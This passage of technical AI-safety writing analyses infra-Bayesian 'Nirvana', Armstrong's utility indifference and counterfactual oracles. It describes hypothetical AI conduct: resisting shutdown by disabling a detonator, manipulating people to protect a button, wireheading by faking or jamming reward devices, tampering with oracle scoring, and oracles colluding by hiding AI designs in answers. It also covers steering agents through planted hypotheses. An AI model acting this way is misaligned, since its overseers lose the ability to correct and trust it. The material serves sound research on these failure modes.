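The term 1 − u is how far the action's utility falls short of the best possible. The agent multiplies this shortfall by the probability that it would take the action, so an unlikely action looks good even if its consequences are terrible. When the set contains several distributions, Murphy picks the one with the largest p(1 − u).

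A single distribution that makes the action likely therefore removes most of the incentive to defy the others. A less likely forecast can still determine the worst case if it is pessimistic enough.

Appel raises the worry that an agent might launch nuclear weapons because it was confident that it wouldn't. The formula shows that this worry is serious for a single forecast. Suppose launching has a utility of 0 and refraining has a utility of 0.9 (invented figures). If the agent thinks it will launch with probability p, launching is worth 1 − p and refraining is worth 0.9 + 0.1p, so launching looks better whenever p is below 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that gave itself a 20% chance of launching would therefore refrain, while one that put the chance at 1% would launch.

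Appel replies that a hypothesis should contain more than one forecast of the agent's own action. If the set of forecasts also includes a distribution in which the agent certainly launches, with a utility of 0, then launching is worth 0 and the agent refrains, no matter how many other distributions make a launch unlikely.

Apart from the good result, Appel considers it appropriate for the forecasting part of the agent to treat the agent's decisions as unpredictable. An agent that diagonalizes can read its own forecast, compute a little further and do the opposite. To the forecasting part, the deciding part is therefore an adversary with more computing power, which is the kind of adversary Knightian uncertainty is meant for.

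The reply requires every heavily weighted hypothesis to include, for each action the agent might take, a distribution that makes the action likely and describes its consequences correctly. A designer who writes the hypotheses by hand can check this, but it is harder to ensure in an agent that finds patterns for itself. After a million decisions without a launch, "this agent does not launch" is a simple, well-supported regularity, and a learner that turned it into a single forecast would recreate the problem. Appel's argument implies that the learner must model its surroundings but leave its own behaviour open, even where that behaviour is easy to predict.

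The problem gets worse when hypotheses contain whole policies. With two actions, two observations and three time steps, the agent has to act at 21 histories, which gives 2²¹, or about two million, deterministic policies. A single distribution over them must give most policies a tiny probability, so nearly all of them have a value of almost 1 after the 1-update. The agent's choice then depends on their relative probabilities. Suppose one policy has a utility of 0.9 and another a utility of 0.5, so they fall short of 1 by 0.1 and 0.5. The agent prefers the worse policy if it is less than a fifth as probable as the better one. Appel concludes that such hypotheses need radical uncertainty about the policy, or diagonalization will determine almost all of the agent's choices.

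### Infinite payoffs

An infinite payoff removes the gradual trade-off. Under the infinity-update, an action has infinite value unless some distribution makes it certain.

In the cosmic ray problem, this ruins the most realistic encoding. With noisy intentions, no distribution makes either direction certain, because there is always a 0.1% chance of a cosmic ray. Going left and going right are then both infinitely good, so the agent has no preference between them. The same happens with the single forecast. Only the encoding with two certain outcomes still works.

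A designer can repair the noisy version by letting the agent update on its intention instead of its movement, as in the model of exploration for transparent Newcomb. Each intention is certain in one of the two distributions. Intending to go left is then worth 0.999 × 0.4 = 0.3996 and intending to go right is worth 0.4995, so the agent goes right. The repair depends on the designer correctly separating intention from accident. If even a slight chance of error is counted as part of the intention, every option has infinite value.

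Infinite payoffs are a bigger problem when an agent mixes hypotheses, because any positive weight on a hypothesis that offers a contradiction would be enough to attract the agent. With the 1-update, such a hypothesis counts only in proportion to its prior weight. In one of Appel's examples, a hypothesis with a weight of 0.1 makes a policy look impossible, and the other 0.9 of the prior makes it likely and bad. The agent gains at most 0.1 from the contradiction, so it avoids the policy if it has a reasonable alternative.

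### Tolls and blackmail

An agent that values an action for being unlikely can lose money to someone who understands this. Suppose the owner of the right-hand path in the single-forecast version of the cosmic ray problem charges a toll worth 0.3. The only trip to the right in the agent's model already has a utility of 0, the lowest possible, so the agent still values going right at 0.999. It pays the toll and ends up with 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, half of what it would have received on the left. With noisy intentions, the toll reduces the value of going right to about 0.2, and the agent goes left.

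Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that one can Dutch-book any agent whose expectations about what an action would lead to differ from its expectations conditional on taking it. To Dutch-book an agent is to offer it bets that it accepts individually but that together guarantee it a loss. The single forecast produces a large gap of this kind, since the agent's expected utility conditional on going right is 0, but it values going right at 0.999. Demski's argument does not automatically apply here, because the 0.999 is almost entirely credit for excluded histories and not an estimate of what the agent will receive. The toll example shows that using this value as a guide to action can still lead to a loss.

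*Functional Decision Theory* points out that anyone who can predict an evidential agent can extract money from it with XOR blackmail, a problem the paper credits to Soares and Fallenstein. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to protect the agent is to make it certain that it will never pay, so that it cannot even consider paying.

The same precaution would backfire with the 1-update. Suppose the agent's only forecast is that it always refuses. In that forecast, the letter arrives only when the house has termites. A policy of paying contradicts the forecast in those cases, so the imaginary payoff replaces the $1,000,000 loss. Paying has a value of 1 and refusing 0.99, so the agent pays. A competent blackmailer will then predict payment and send the letter whenever there are no termites.

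### A planted hypothesis

An adversary might try to steer an agent by getting a false hypothesis into its prior. The following worked example applies Appel's update rule to invented figures, but the example and the thresholds are not Appel's.

An agent can take action A or action X. A hypothesis H, with prior weight w, makes it certain that the agent takes A, for a utility of 0.5. The rest of the prior leaves the choice open and values A at 0.5 and X at 0.1. With the 1-update, the two actions have these values:

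- A: w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × 0.5 = 0.5
- X: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9w

The agent takes X if w exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. If w is 50%, it values X at 0.55 and takes it, but receives 0.1. H contains no reason to take X and no description of what X would do. The adversary gets the agent to take X by predicting A.

If the values of A and X are a and x, the general threshold is w > (a − x)/(1 − x).

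| Situation | Value of A | Value of X | Weight H needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 44% |
| X is nearly as good as A | 0.5 | 0.49 | Above 2% |
| X is a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0 | Above 50% |
| X is a catastrophe and A is excellent | 0.9 | 0 | Above 90% |
| Original example with real rewards divided by ten | 0.05 | 0.01 | Above 4% |
| Original example with an infinite payoff | 0.5 | 0.1 | Any weight above zero |

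A planted hypothesis needs little weight to provoke a small mistake but a lot to provoke a disaster, provided the agent has a good alternative. Shrinking the real rewards removes much of this protection. A designer might shrink them to ensure that Murphy avoids wrong predictions, as discussed earlier for bounded rewards, but in the example this makes a planted hypothesis roughly eleven times as effective.

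An outsider could try to plant H by controlling the data from which the agent forms its hypotheses. A designer could plant it by accident, by including a reassuring forecast of the agent's behaviour. H could also come from a prior that includes every computer program. Some researchers worry that such a prior is malign, meaning that some of its programs simulate intelligent beings who could choose their predictions to manipulate whoever uses the prior. A comment on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives this worry as one reason to take adversarial examples seriously, since they may correspond to real problems in very capable agents.

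A predictor could also announce a forecast. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if an agent acts as predicted, a predictor can control it by choosing which prediction to reveal. An agent that does the opposite of whatever it hears escapes this control, because a predictor cannot truthfully tell it what it will do next. But a dishonest predictor can steer that agent just as easily by announcing the action it does not want the agent to take. An agent is safe from both kinds of predictor only if it chooses its response to every possible announcement in advance, based on the consequences, as an updateless agent does.

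### What the agent learns by refuting it

Once the agent has taken X, at a loss of 0.4, H no longer affects any of its decisions. H gave X a probability of zero, so the update assigns H the same value of 1 whatever the agent does next. If H had given X a probability of 1%, it would keep a hundredth of the influence of a distribution that was certain of X. Appel describes taking X as striking a blow against a false hypothesis that denied the agent a free choice.

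Logical-induction agents show what can happen without such a test. *Two Major Obstacles* considers one that chooses between $5 and $10. A logical inductor's probabilities behave like prices in a market of simple trading programs. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional bets that make the $10 look worse than the $5. The agent then takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 are void because the agent never takes it. The trader therefore loses nothing and can do the same in every round.

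A reader asked whether it would help to add traders who keep the probability of each action above some minimum before the agent decides. The reply was that this changes nothing unless the agent sometimes takes the $10, because the dishonest trader loses money only when it does. Random exploration would achieve this, but *Two Major Obstacles* warns that taking every bad action with a small probability could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. An agent with a 0.1% chance of exploring at each decision has a 63% chance of exploring at least once in a thousand decisions. Diagonalization achieves the same thing without randomness, and under the 1-update the agent still gives some weight to hypotheses in which the action is harmful.

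What the agent learns this way may not apply to its ordinary conduct. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A theft on a random impulse might go unpredicted and unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a habit of stealing. Their example concerns exploration, but an action taken to defy a forecast is also unexpected, so the agent learns what happens when others don't expect the action, which can differ from what happens when they do.

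Repetition lowers the weight a planted hypothesis needs to change the agent's action. Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds, its utility is the average over all of them, and a contradiction in any round gives the whole run a utility of 1, as in Gelb's repeated games. If H predicts A in every round, the agent can refute it by taking X once, which lowers its utility under the rest of the prior by only 0.004. A weight of 0.8% on H is now enough to make the agent do this. The damage is also small, because H is refuted after one round and no longer affects what the agent does.

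An adversary can do more harm by planting many hypotheses. Suppose there are 100, each making A certain in a different round and leaving the other 99 rounds open. One X then refutes only one hypothesis. If the hypotheses share a total weight W equally, taking X in every round refutes them all and is worth W + (1 − W) × 0.1. This beats taking A throughout when W exceeds 4/9, and the agent then loses 0.4 in each of the 100 rounds. This can happen even when no hypothesis has more than half a percent of the prior.

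*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a similar trap for a different kind of agent, which acts on the most optimistic model its experience has not yet refuted. The agent can press a button that always delivers an electric shock. Its models include one in which the shocks stop after the first press, one in which they stop after the second, and so on indefinitely. Each shock refutes one model, but another always remains in which the next press is worthwhile, so the agent keeps pressing.

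The infra-Bayesian agent has some protection against this because the weights in its prior must sum to 1. If the prior stays fixed as the run gets longer, less and less planted weight is left for the later rounds. Eventually the agent would lose more by refuting what remains than it would gain, and the share of rounds it loses shrinks towards zero. This agrees with Kosoy's guarantee for patient agents. To keep exploiting the agent, the adversary would have to know the length of the run and prepare for all of it.

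### When a predictor really errs

A perfect predictor never gives the agent an opportunity to contradict it, but real predictors make mistakes. If the agent's hypothesis includes the predictor's error rate, the agent treats a mistake as an ordinary event and expects no special reward for it. The problem is harder when the agent assumes that an unreliable predictor is perfect.

The agent's first decision is usually still correct. In Newcomb's problem with $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In counterfactual mugging with a $100 payment and a $1,000,000 prize, paying is the better policy if Omega's accuracy is above 50.005%. A designer who mistakes a 90% predictor for a perfect one therefore gets the same first decision as one who models it correctly.

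The mistake affects the agent's later decisions if the predictor errs. Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box and finds it empty. No Nirvana follows, and the agent has $0. Its hypothesis gave this history a probability of zero, so under that hypothesis every policy now has equal value. If the prior also contains a hypothesis that the predictor errs 1% of the time, the agent can use that one instead, since it allowed for the empty box. Otherwise, the agent has no basis for any further decision.

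The agent doesn't come to prefer errors, because a refuted hypothesis assigns the same utility whatever the agent does. An agent that counts the real gains from wrong predictions can behave much worse. *Asymptotic Decision Theory* discusses a problem in which Omega predicts which of two boxes the agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, and the agent values that box itself at $10. An agent that judges each box by what it would have paid in earlier rounds always has reason to regret its choice and ends up switching between the boxes. Taking either box every time against the same predictions would have averaged about $500, but the agent averages about $5.

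With Nirvana, the agent considers only the payoffs for correct predictions, which are $10 for the shiny box and nothing for the plain one, so it always takes the shiny box. Maximin alone would lead to the same choice, because the $1,000 is never the worst case.

The problem is more serious if the agent can cause errors. Suppose it can jam Omega's scanner, which turns the prediction into a coin toss. A careful designer would treat the jammed prediction as a random event independent of the agent's policy, so a mismatch would not count as a contradiction. If the designer mistakenly keeps counting mismatches as contradictions, jamming leads to a contradiction half the time in every environment, which violates Kosoy and Appel's requirement that Murphy always be able to avoid Nirvana. If Nirvana has a bounded utility of 1 and the best ordinary utility is 0.5, the agent would value jamming at 0.75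 and would jam the scanner whenever it could.

### Wireheading

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines *wireheading* as an agent manipulating the apparatus that measures its reward instead of pursuing the objective the reward is meant to encourage. It treats this as a special case of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a badly specified reward. In other cases, the apparatus works as designed but measures a poor stand-in for what the designer wants, and better specification can fix the problem. To prevent wireheading, the designer has to keep the agent from gaining control over the reward signal.

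An imaginary payoff inside a hypothesis is a number the agent uses to compare policies. No device in the world delivers it, so the agent has no meter to tamper with. A false or careless hypothesis can still mislead the agent, as with the planted H or the jammed scanner.

This changes if an engineer turns the payoff into a real signal, for example with a device that records the predictor's forecast, compares it with the agent's action and sends the maximum reward when they differ. The agent could now alter the record, interfere with the predictor or fake the device's output. Suppose its best honest policy has a utility of 0.5, while faking the output works at least 60% of the time and otherwise yields nothing, so that faking is worth at least 0.6. Worst-case reasoning restrains the agent only while it is unsure whether the fake would work, and favours tampering once the agent learns the 60%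 figure.

The original form of Nirvana comes close to this arrangement, because Kosoy and Appel represent it as a special observation, N. In the theory, only a contradiction produces N, but in a physical system N might be a code that the sensors can transmit, and an agent with access to its sensors might find a way to send it. A practical argument for Gelb's version, in which probability disappears after a contradiction, is that it has no such code.

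Capping a real reward may not be enough to stop agents from pursuing it instead of their task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested agents with a signal that rewarded them for relieving an internal need, with a provable cap on the total they could earn from it. The researchers trained the agents on two tasks with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In both, the agents relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving the task, although solving it was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked. Agents that could relieve the need themselves did worse than agents with no signal. Adding a modest penalty for resetting the need restored task performance.

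These agents did not use Nirvana, so the experiment is evidence about a mismatch detector only by analogy. It counts against the assumption that a bounded reward is safe because honest work would earn more. Trained agents do not always find the optimal policy, and tampering can be easier to learn. A maximal reward for mismatches would give them a stronger reason to tamper, since it would usually exceed anything honest work could earn.

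Another approach is to change how the agent evaluates its future. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, who concluded that self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent judges possible futures by its current utility function. An agent that judges each future by the utility function it would have at that time has a reason to give itself one that is easy to satisfy. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna later identified similar conditions for tampering with the process that produces the reward. An agent that optimises its current reward function has no incentive to replace it.

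For a mismatch detector, this would solve only part of the problem. If the agent's current utility function rewards real mismatches, the agent gains nothing by faking the detector's output, because that does not make the prediction wrong. It still gains by jamming the predictor, because that causes a real mismatch. In the terms of *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading*, jamming would be reward hacking without wireheading, because the detector would correctly report a mismatch that the designer never wanted. To remove the incentive, the designer has to leave the payoff inside the agent's hypotheses and ensure that real prediction errors add no utility.

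## Placing all value on a nearly impossible event

Nirvana is a payoff for something that cannot happen. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a related design in which all of an agent's utility depends on a nearly impossible event. The agent has accurate beliefs and maximises ordinary expected utility, but it behaves as if the event were certain.

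### Utility that counts only if W occurs

Let u be the agent's original utility function and W an event with a very small probability. The new utility function is

U′ = 1_W · u,

where 1_W equals 1 in histories where W occurs and 0 in all others. The expected value of a policy π is then

E[U′ | π] = P(W | π) × E[u | W, π].

If P(W | π) is the same positive number for every policy, multiplying all the values by it doesn't change their ranking. The policy that maximises U′ is therefore the one that maximises u assuming W occurs.

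Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event *unriggable* if, after any history, its probability does not depend on the agent's policy. They prove the result for unriggable events and allow any constant c in place of the zero. They compare two agents betting on a coin. One is sure it will land tails. The other has accurate beliefs, but its reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads. Both will bet on tails at any odds, because the second agent loses no reward if the coin lands heads.

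Suppose an agent can do a job itself or delegate it to a second machine. Let W be the event that the second machine fails to start, which has a probability of one in a million. The utilities in this example are invented.

| | u if W occurs | u otherwise | Expected u | Expected U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 0 | 10 | 9.99999 | 0 |
| Do the job itself | 6 | 4 | 4.000002 | 0.000006 |

An agent that maximises u delegates, while one that maximises U′ does the job itself, even though it still puts the chance of a failure at one in a million. The agent only compares 0.000006 with zero, so it doesn't matter how small the number is.

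A designer could try to get the same behaviour by giving the agent a false belief, but a capable agent might discover the truth, and the error could spread to its other beliefs. A reader raised the worry about spreading errors in the discussion under *an oracle standard trick*, where Armstrong recommends the method for question-answering systems. Armstrong replied that the method gives the system no false beliefs. He also expected an agent that rewrites itself to be more likely to keep an unusual utility function than an unusual way of making decisions.

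### False thermodynamic miracles

Armstrong's physical version of the design uses a signal that travels down a wire through a noisy gas. The signal almost always arrives intact, but very rarely the random motion of the molecules erases it and writes a random signal in its place. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle. The first AI has utility only in histories where this happens.

The signal is a 100-digit binary code that switches on a second AI. If a miracle replaces it with 100 random digits, the chance that they match the code is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The first AI therefore acts as if the second will almost certainly stay off. A designer might use this to keep the first AI from making plans that rely on the second or exploit it.

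In reality, the code arrives and the second AI starts. As far as the first AI can tell, either nothing disturbed the signal or a miracle overwrote it with an identical one. Its actions have value only in the second case, so it acts as if a miracle had occurred. The miracle is "false" because the designers know that the signal got through undisturbed.

The first AI expects all along that it will have to change course, but it doesn't prepare, because in nearly all the histories where it changes course, its utility is zero whatever it does. Among the histories where its actions can affect its utility, the code arrives in only one out of 2¹⁰⁰.

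The design works only while the AI cannot rule out a miracle. If it could inspect the gas and see that nothing unusual had happened, it would value all its options equally. One reader of *an oracle standard trick* expected an agent that cares only about miracles to end up in a "catatonic state".

### The counterfactual oracle

In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. It can still affect the world through its readers. An oracle that forecasts a company's collapse may cause the collapse by frightening investors, and a very capable one might write an answer that persuades people to release it.

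Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst, which is that at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release and earn it the maximum reward. Their *counterfactual oracle* has no reason to give that answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" event E hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true value of the quantity F that the question asked about, and scores the answer o. In all other cases, the oracle gets zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

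R = 1_E × S(F, o).

S is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate. One example is −(F − o)². Given an erasure, its expected value is

−Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)²,

which is highest when o = E[F | E]. Nobody reads the answer in an erasure, so the answer cannot change F. The oracle reports what it would expect to happen if nobody ever saw its report.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network oracle in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people see a forecast, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 makes 7.8 if people see a forecast of 6. A self-fulfilling forecast for that company would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones, as intended.

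The scoring system must be able to check the answer even though nobody acts on it. For example, someone who asks whether a medical treatment works will get a useful answer only if researchers still test the treatment after an erasure.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong's work on these designs grew out of a proposal for controlling an AI whose goals its makers do not fully understand. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard with a detonator who will destroy an AI if it turns against people. An AI that loses utility by being destroyed has a reason to disable the detonator. *Utility indifference* proposes removing this reason by compensating the AI for the lost utility.

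Let X be a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1. For each possible history up to X, let U₁ be the AI's expected utility if X = 1 and U₀ its expected utility if X = 0. The new utility function adds U₀ − U₁ to every history in which X = 1. If the AI expects 100 when it survives and 5 when it is destroyed, the compensation is 95. Both outcomes then have an expected utility of 100, so the AI would not give up even a little utility to make survival more likely.

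Unlike U′, this function keeps some value in both branches. The two designs meet in *indifference utility functions*, where a button is supposed to switch the AI from utility function u to utility function v but has a small chance ε of failing. If someone presses the button and the switch succeeds, the AI receives v plus

C = E(u | press, switch fails) − E(v | press, switch succeeds).

The expected value of a press is then E(u | press, switch fails). Before the press, the AI evaluates it as if the button never worked, even though the button nearly always works.

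*Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, reports an objection that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein raised to the compensation. The formula subtracts what the AI expects under v, so an AI that ruins its prospects under v receives more compensation. If those prospects fall from 5 to −1,000, the compensation in the earlier example rises from 95 to 1,100, and the AI loses nothing. It therefore has no reason to preserve the code that makes it shut down properly.

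*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) tested a version that, on shutdown, gives the AI the reward it expected to get once it had reached the state with the button. The AI could still gain by avoiding that state, or by turning itself into an agent without a button. The paper suggests giving the AI the reward it would have got by avoiding shutdown altogether.

### If the agent can influence W

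The argument for U′ fails if the agent can change the probability of W. In the example with the second machine, suppose the agent can sabotage the machine. Sabotage would make W certain but reduce the value of the agent doing the job itself from 6 to 1. Expected U′ would rise from 0.000006 to 1, so the agent would choose sabotage.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same incentive in a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks. The robot earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 for asking for someone's ID, and 1 if a human check of a random 1% of visitors finds that it made a mistake. Half the visitors are adults, and the robot can identify them by their looks with two-thirds accuracy. An honest robot earns about 0.50 per visitor, while one that gives everyone a wristband earns 0.99.

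The rare-event design fixes this by counting rewards only for visitors a human checks. The human corrects any wrong wristband, so giving one to a teenager no longer leads to an extra drink sale. The robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. This works because the robot cannot influence which visitors the human checks.

When the agent can influence an event, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest replacing the event with a question about a default policy. The reward for selling a drink could depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. The robot can't change the answer, but people can then no longer steer the robot by changing who actually has a wristband.

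Rewarding the agent for E[u | W, π] directly, without the factor P(W | π), removes the incentive to cause W but creates an incentive to make W coincide with good luck. Arbital describes an AI that always puts a weight of 75% on histories where a button stays unpressed and 25% on the rest. An asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, and the AI commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid now misses in every history where the button stays unpressed, so the AI calculates that the chance of a hit has dropped to 25%, even though the asteroid's course hasn't changed.

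### Neglect of the ordinary world

Even if W is unriggable, the agent gives no weight to histories in which W does not occur. In the first example, people lose 6 units of utility in 999,999 cases out of a million because the agent does not delegate. U′ places no limit on this loss, so the agent would accept a disaster in all those cases for a slight improvement in the remaining one.

*two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a case where this makes an AI hostile. A button is meant to switch the AI to a new goal. There is a tiny probability that a hidden mechanism blocks the button, and an equal probability that another mechanism presses it. All the AI's utility lies in these two cases, where physical force on the button has no effect, so the AI has no reason to touch or guard it. But if people try to press the button and it is blocked, they may try to stop the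 AI with bombs. The AI prefers policies that prevent this, for example by manipulating people psychologically. Since it can't see whether a mechanism is active, any manipulation it does in advance also happens in the ordinary world.

Operators could promise not to use bombs, but the post calls this a brittle and unrealistic fix. Its author wanted a form of indifference that does not ignore most of the probability, but was unsure whether one exists.

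An oracle has fewer ways to do harm because it only chooses answers, but the same neglect makes those answers less useful. Readers of *an oracle standard trick* pointed out that if businesses and armies depend on an oracle, it will forecast a world where they have suddenly lost access to it. That world differs more from the real one the more useful the oracle has been.

This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies. A counterfactual oracle can forecast an accident that its own warning will prevent.

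### Recording W and scoring the answer

In a real system, some device has to record whether W occurred. If the device can make mistakes, a very rare W is a poor choice. Suppose W has a probability of one in a million and a sensor wrongly reports it once in 10,000 cases. Then about 99% of the reports are false. An agent whose utility depends on the report would plan almost entirely for sensor errors, and it could gain still more by faking the report (wireheading).

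The oracle avoids the detection problem because the random draw that causes an erasure can also send a signal to the scoring system. The scoring system is still a possible target for tampering. Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume that it is secure, but in the discussion under *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one critic argued that this only moves the problem elsewhere. The critic's concern was that an oracle might alter the scoring system to match its answer, and people could not catch it because they are not allowed to look under this design.

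A defender replied that the system could be very simple. It could obtain the true value without looking at the oracle's answer, then compute the distance between the two numbers. This leaves little to manipulate, though it restricts the oracle to questions with numerical answers.

The oracle must also care only about its current question. A reader of *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that gives the same persuasive answer every time, knowing that someone will eventually read it and reward it. The reply was that each episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so a later reward does not count. The reader objected that this assumes a cooperative AI. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises a related problem for oracles trained on historical data. Several policies could fit the data equally well, so good performance in training does not guarantee that an oracle is "consequence-blind", meaning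 that it ignores the effects of its own predictions.

Random erasure offers some protection here. In the same discussion of counterfactual oracles, a commenter cited Paul Christiano's argument for choosing training cases at random after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict which cases will be chosen, it has no way to behave well only in those.

An oracle that learns from erasures needs them fairly often. With a 1% chance of erasure, it receives one score per hundred questions on average, and with a one-in-a-million chance, it receives one per million. An agent that already has a good model of the world doesn't have this problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes such an oracle, in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world it uses for planning. Its users never have to give up a real answer, but the quality of the answers depends on the model.

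### Bets and deals

An agent that maximises U′ will accept terrible bets on W. Suppose someone offers it $1 if W occurs in exchange for everything it owns if W does not. Both parties know that the agent will almost certainly lose, but the agent accepts because only the $1 affects U′, so better information would not protect it. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes such bets as one of the design's two basic failures.

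Oracles have no money to bet, but they could make deals with each other. *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes two counterfactual oracles that each hide an AI design in the last digits of a forecast. The AI would give the other oracle the maximum reward. Suppose each oracle's answer has an independent 1% chance of being erased. In 99% of the cases where the first oracle's answer is erased, and so counts towards its reward, people read the second oracle's answer and might build the AI it describes. Each oracle can therefore get help in the histories it values by offering help in histories it places no value on.

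Armstrong concedes the problem but thinks that whether such a deal happens depends on how the oracles make decisions and what precautions people take. One remedy is to use a single random draw for all the oracles, so that whenever one answer counts, nobody reads any of them. Armstrong has also proposed an oracle that first assumes every copy of its reasoning will give some default answer, then chooses its own. This oracle turns down all such deals, but it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

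### Comparison with Nirvana

| | All value on W | Nirvana |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the special event | Tiny but above zero | Zero if the predictor is perfect |
| Decision rule | Expected value | Worst case |
| What earns the special value | Outcomes in which W occurs | Contradicting a hard-coded policy |

If W had a probability of exactly zero, every policy would have an expected U′ of zero and the agent would have no preferences. Armstrong's compensation formula can fail similarly, because it can require dividing zero by zero if the AI learns that one result of X is impossible. This is one reason Armstrong recommends a quantum event, whose probability stays fixed. Nirvana needs no such event, because a perfect predictor's mistake can be impossible in reality as long as the agent would expose it in the environment where it happens.

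The decision rule also matters. If u is never negative and a maximin agent's set includes an environment where W never occurs, every policy has a worst-case utility of zero under U′. An averaging agent with Nirvana instead tries to bring about the contradiction.

The third difference is in what a designer has to specify. With U′, the agent chooses based only on what would happen if W occurred, so errors in u or in the agent's model of histories where W occurs directly affect its behaviour. With Nirvana, the designer doesn't have to describe anything after the contradiction, and the ordinary histories determine the choice.

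The two designs can also have opposite effects, since Nirvana makes an agent take account of what others predict about it and the rare event makes it ignore those predictions. Suppose Omega's prediction in Newcomb's problem is sent over a noisy wire to the machine that fills the box, and one time in a million a random bit replaces it. An agent that values only those cases treats the contents of the box as a coin toss. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so the agent takes both boxes. Omega almost always predicts this and the prediction almost always reaches the machine, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000. Ignoring predictions is useful, however, in an oracle that should not care how people react to its answers.

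## Learning from repeated play, and the first implementation

In most of the examples so far, the agent knows the rules from the start, including what the predictor does with its prediction. An agent that meets a predictor in the world has to learn these rules from its own actions and rewards. Standard learning algorithms often fail to do this, however many rounds they play.

### What standard learners converge to

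Suppose an autonomous car chooses a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and it has fewer accidents on careful days. But once careful cars are common and people know it, other drivers start cutting in front of them, which makes careful driving slower and removes some of its safety benefit. The trial measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, which differs from the effect of a policy of driving carefully every day.

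*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce *Newcomblike decision processes*. These are policy-dependent environments in which the agent may act at random and the environment responds to the probabilities of its actions. The paper studies value-based learners, which estimate the future reward of each action in each state, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others.

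In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor expects one-boxing with the same probability. One-boxing earns a reward of 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 otherwise. Two-boxing earns 5 more in either case. A policy's average reward is therefore 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

However, the learner compares actions, and two-boxing pays 5 more on average whatever p is. It therefore two-boxes more often, which lowers p and makes both actions pay less. If it settles on a policy while continuing to explore, that policy is two-boxing, which earns 5 per round instead of 10.

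Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best available when the environment responds to that policy. A value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and, in the long run, it almost always takes the action it estimates to be best. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring too early can still settle on one-boxing, because it no longer collects evidence that two-boxing pays more.

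This failure depends on the predictor forecasting the policy. If the predictor forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy, the average reward depends only on the action, and an ordinary learner finds that one-boxing earns a higher reward. Kosoy acknowledges that classical reinforcement learning succeeds in the original Newcomb's problem.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus where Death knows only the probability that the man chooses each city, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An *ε-greedy* learner cannot settle on an even split, because it takes the action with the highest estimated reward except for a small probability ε of exploring. A *softmax* learner can, because it gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated reward, and it favours the best action more strongly over time. But the paper constructs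 a problem with three actions where the softmax learner almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of the three, and the rewards near that mixture push the learner away from it.

The experiments show both outcomes. In one experiment, the man gets a reward of 5 if Death catches him in Aleppo, 0 if Death catches him in Damascus, and 10 if he escapes. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Softmax learners reliably found it if they reduced their exploration slowly enough. The researchers ran at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for each rate of reduction.

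In the other experiment, the learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the learner. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs, ε-greedy learners kept switching their favoured move, staying with each new favourite for longer than the last. Five runs with softmax learners did not settle either. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither type of learner converges in this game.

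A learner can avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions, because it then observes that one-boxing policies earn more. The drawback is that there are so many policies, about two million even in the earlier three-step example. Kosoy says that a standard algorithm for slot-machine problems could already provide an infra-Bayesian learner of this kind, but dismisses it as blind trial and error. A useful learner should also exploit regularities in its world.

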